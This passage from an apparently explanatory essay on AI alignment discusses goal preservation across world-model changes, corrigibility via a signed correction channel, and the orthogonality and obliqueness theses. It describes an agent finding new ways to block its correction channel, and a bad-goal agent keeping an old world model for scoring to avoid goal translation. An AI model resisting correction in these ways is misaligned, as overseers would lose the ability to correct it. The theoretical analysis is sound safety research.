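"Correction" may still be easier to preserve than "happiness". Designers can choose the channel, and could require a digital signature, whose validity is a mathematical property that new physics wouldn't change. But a signature proves only that someone used the key, not that they had the authority to use it or understood what they were approving. Authority and understanding are human concepts, and Yudkowsky has argued that corrigibility depends heavily on such concepts. A change of model could also reveal new ways to block the channel. The transformation discourages only those that leave the agent worse off, so designers would have to make sure that all of them do.

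### What follows for the orthogonality thesis

None of this refutes the claim that intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted version of the claim. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this for some goal must hold that no efficient agent with that goal could exist, and that a society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build one.

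He leaves aside whether goals and intelligence can vary freely over time, and how an agent's symbols come to refer to the world. His thesis is about which agents could exist, so it would still hold even if no agent could keep its goal while learning, because someone could give the agent its goal after its world model had matured.

A method that preserved every goal through learning would preserve a poisoner's goal as faithfully as a doctor's. Hudson's transformation is similarly neutral, since whoever controls the channel can replace a goal that benefits everyone with one that serves a few people. Hudson leaves the choice of goals to society.

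A method that worked for only some goals would limit which goals could last, but those goals need not be good. If translating a goal into a new world model depends on natural latents, a goal about the amount of iron in a warehouse should persist more easily than one about dignity. Agents whose world models changed many times might then tend to keep simple physical goals and lose humane ones.

It is also possible that nobody will find a satisfactory method. A commenter on *the obliqueness thesis*, evidently its author, argues that extending human values requires translating them, and that the translated values differ from the originals. The post disputes a stronger form of orthogonality, which holds that a goal makes an intelligent agent no harder to build, apart from the difficulty of computing the goal. Researchers' trouble with translation is some evidence against that form, but only weak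 evidence that translation is impossible, because few people have worked on it and most of their methods cover only small models.

Even a proof that a bad goal can't be carried over to a new world model would offer little reassurance. An agent with such a goal could use the new model for prediction and keep the old one just for scoring outcomes, with some loss of accuracy.
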